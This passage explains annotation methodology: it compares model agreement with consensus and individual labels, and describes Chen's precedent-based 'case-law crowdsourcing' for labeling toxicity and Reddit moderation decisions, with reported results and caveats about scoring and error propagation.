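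The independent labels can also change how a later result looks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' model matched 79.9% of the labels that human annotators had agreed on after discussion, slightly more than the 79.2% agreement between individual annotators before it. But a consensus contains fewer individual mistakes, so it is easier to match. Because the researchers had kept the individual labels from before the discussion, they could also compare the model with those, and it matched only 74.8%, though its Krippendorff's alpha was still slightly higher than the humans' (0.60 against 0.59).

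### Using settled items as precedents

A well-documented discussion can also help with later items. Suppose a group decides that "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." is toxic because it treats the other person like a child. An annotator who later has to label "Google is free, sweetie." can apply the group's reasoning without another discussion.

Chen calls the procedure for looking up earlier decisions case-law crowdsourcing. Software finds past cases with similar text, and the annotator can exclude irrelevant sentences from the search. The annotator then sorts the useful cases into positive precedents, whose reasoning also applies to the new item, and negative precedents, which look similar but whose reasoning doesn't apply. For "Look it up, the link is in my first post", the Google comment might be a negative precedent, since nothing in the new comment treats anyone like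 a child. If all the positive precedents have the same label, the new item gets that label; otherwise it stays undetermined.

Chen tested this on 25 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Five annotators judged each post with precedents, and five others used written guidelines with fixed examples. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard error of their judgments averaged 0.227 with precedents and 0.406 with guidelines.

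The scoring may explain some of this difference. Annotators with guidelines had to choose a side, scored as −1 or 1, while annotators with precedents could also end up undetermined, scored as 0. If five annotators split three to two between the sides, the standard error is 0.49. If the two dissenters are undetermined instead, it falls to 0.24, even though the same number of people support the majority's answer. The measure also captures only consistency, which would rise if everyone copied the same bad precedent.

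Annotators don't reliably notice when good precedents are missing. When Chen removed the ten most similar past cases for each post, annotators chose about as many positive precedents as before (1.21 each, up from 1.15), but the share who chose the most popular one for a post fell from 52.8% to 43.0%. A requester can therefore treat scattered choices of precedent as a sign that an item may need its own discussion.

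Chen and Zhang (2023) also measured accuracy in *Case Law Grounding*. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether comments should stay up, and 60 people from Prolific, in two groups, to rate toxicity. Participants used either written rules or 15 similar past cases. In four of the five groups, decisions based on past cases were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than those based on rules. In the fifth, the difference was not significant.

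In those four groups, the gain appeared only when precedents were binding, meaning that the system derived the decision from the cases participants had marked as applicable. When the same participants read the cases and decided for themselves, they were not significantly more accurate than people using rules. The fifth group showed the opposite pattern, with a 20-point gain for participants' own decisions. A requester can collect both kinds of decision and compare them on a sample with reference answers. The number of cases shown made no consistent difference, but Chen and Zhang advise against showing very few because results with one or three were unpredictable.

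"Accurate" here means matching what the same communities or groups had decided before. The precedents also came from those earlier decisions, so the experiment shows that past cases are a good way to pass on a group's habits, whether or not those habits are sound. The past cases didn't come from structured discussions, so whether a discussion's reasons make a case more useful as a precedent is still untested.

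A cautious requester would make a case binding only if two separate groups reached the same result or the requester issued a ruling. The requester can show later annotators unresolved items as a warning that people disagree, but those items shouldn't determine new labels. Precedents also have to stay out of any test set, because annotators who can look up the answer will seem more accurate than they are.

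Labels based on the same precedent aren't independent either. If 40 later labels follow the Google case and the group misjudged it, all 40 may be wrong. Chen suggests storing which precedents each annotator used, so that when someone overturns a case, the requester can find the labels that depended on it. If 12 of the 40 cite no other positive precedent, the requester should review those first. Chen also suggests giving precedents an expiry date, after which annotators judge the case again, because a group's norms can change even when nobody challenges the old decision.
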